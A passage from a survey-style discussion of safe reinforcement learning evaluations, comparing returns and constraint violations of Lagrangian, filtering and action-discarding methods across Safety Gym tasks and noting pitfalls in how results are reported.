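Even the same algorithm on the same task can get very different returns in different experiments. On PointGoal1, with a limit of 25, Lagrangian PPO had a return of 13.0 in tests by OmniSafe, 16.0 in tests by Moghimi and Ávila Pires, and 22.8 in tests by Spoor and colleagues. A new method with a return of 20 would look clearly better than the first result but worse than the last. Training length probably explains part of the difference, because the last experiment ran for 35 million steps and the first for 10 million.

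Changing the constraint limit has a similar effect. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the usual limit of 25 to 0, which made training unstable for the Lagrangian methods and kept them from earning a reasonable reward. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) used a limit of 0.1 and found that performance can drop sharply when the Lagrangian weight changes too fast. A poorly tuned baseline can therefore make a discarding method look better than it is.

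Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that several papers, including the one on constrained variational policy optimization, also alter the tasks by changing the length of a simulation step or switching off random layouts. Either change can substantially affect return and cost.

The same method can violate constraints at different rates in training and testing. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* used a fixed safety weight during training, partly to encourage exploration, and adjusted it in testing. Its test figures therefore make it look safer than it was during training. The tests also used the policy's average action instead of a random sample, and covered 50 episodes per policy. If one episode in 100 ends in disaster, a 50-episode test will include no disasters about 60% of the time.

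Most of these experiments use five or fewer seeds, and researchers sometimes choose settings after seeing the results, as Markgraf and colleagues did with their penalty weights. Methods that start with a simulator, a safe controller or a trained filter, like those of Oh and colleagues, have an advantage that violation counts don't reflect.

An average cost can hide rare but severe failures. On PointCircle2, one of the simpler versions of UCP had an average cost of 4.5 and exceeded the budget of 25 in 0.2% of episodes. Those episodes contained about 300 unsafe steps each. *SHAPO* (2026), which modifies policy updates to make exploration safer, found a similar problem on the Ant and Walker robots. The comparison methods lowered the average cost, but only the versions with modified updates consistently reduced the cost of the worst episodes.

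### Where return fell, held and rose

The table puts changes in return beside changes in violations. The last two rows compare one constrained agent with another, so their return figures leave out most of the price of the constraint:

| Study and task | Method | Discards actions? | Compared with | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sue and colleagues, steered car | Safety filter | Yes | No constraint | −85% | 98.3% → 0% of episodes |
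| Goodall and Belardinelli, PointGoal1 | RECREG | Yes | DreamerV3 | −22% | −91% |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, PointGoal2 | RECREG | Yes | DreamerV3 | −62% | −89% |
| Stolz and colleagues, Walker2D | Ray mask | Yes | PPO without the power cap | −11% | 99.95% → 0% of actions |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, drone | Filter in training and testing, α = 1 | Yes | No filter | −4% | 82.8% → 0.22% of training steps |
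| Cao and colleagues, Cartpole | SimplexRL | Yes | Soft Actor-Critic | −20% | 74.4 → 0 |
| Cao and colleagues, quadruped | SimplexRL | Yes | Soft Actor-Critic | +213% | 1,896 → 0.2 |
| Cao and colleagues, Cartpole | AutoSafe | Only at the boundary | Soft Actor-Critic | −0.2% | 74.4 → 0 |
| OmniSafe, PointGoal1 | Lagrangian TRPO | No | TRPO | −32% | −50% |
| OmniSafe, PointGoal2 | Lagrangian TRPO | No | TRPO | −82% | −87% |
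| OmniSafe, Ant speed limit | Lagrangian TRPO | No | TRPO | −50% | −98% |
| Moghimi and Ávila Pires, CarGoal1 | UCP | No | Ordinary Lagrangian version | −9% | 29.2% → 9.4% of episodes over budget |
| Hao and colleagues, CarGoal | CCPO | No | Lagrangian PPO | +11% | 48.5% → 0.5% of episodes |

Return fell most where the safe alternatives were poor or the rewarding behaviour was forbidden, as with the steered car and the Ant robot. It fell little, if at all, where the robot could do nearly the same thing safely, as on Cartpole. Return rose where violations were hindering the task, as with the quadruped and the car in the Circle task of Oh and colleagues.

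The two Goal tasks allow a rough comparison between discarding and penalties. RECREG and Lagrangian TRPO both lost far more return on the crowded PointGoal2 than on PointGoal1, so the layout seems to affect the loss more than whether the method discards actions. RECREG lost less return on both tasks and cut violations by a larger percentage, but it built on a different algorithm, so discarding may not explain its better results.

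Moghimi and Ávila Pires examined how different obstacles reduce return by training an agent on CarGoal2 with separate budgets for entering hazard patches, touching vases and moving vases. With every budget at zero, its return was −0.3. Allowing 25 units of hazard cost raised the return to 2.4, and allowing 25 units for moving vases raised it to 6.6. Allowing both raised it to 13.3, a gain well above the sum of the two separate gains. Many of the useful routes probably pass both patches and vases, so an agent allowed to violate only one constraint can't use them.

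Geometry doesn't fully explain these results. On PointPush1, the library's Lagrangian PPO had a return of 1.3 and a cost of 24.3, while one of the simpler versions of UCP, also a Lagrangian method with an ordinary average budget, had a return of 18.4 and a cost of 21.0.
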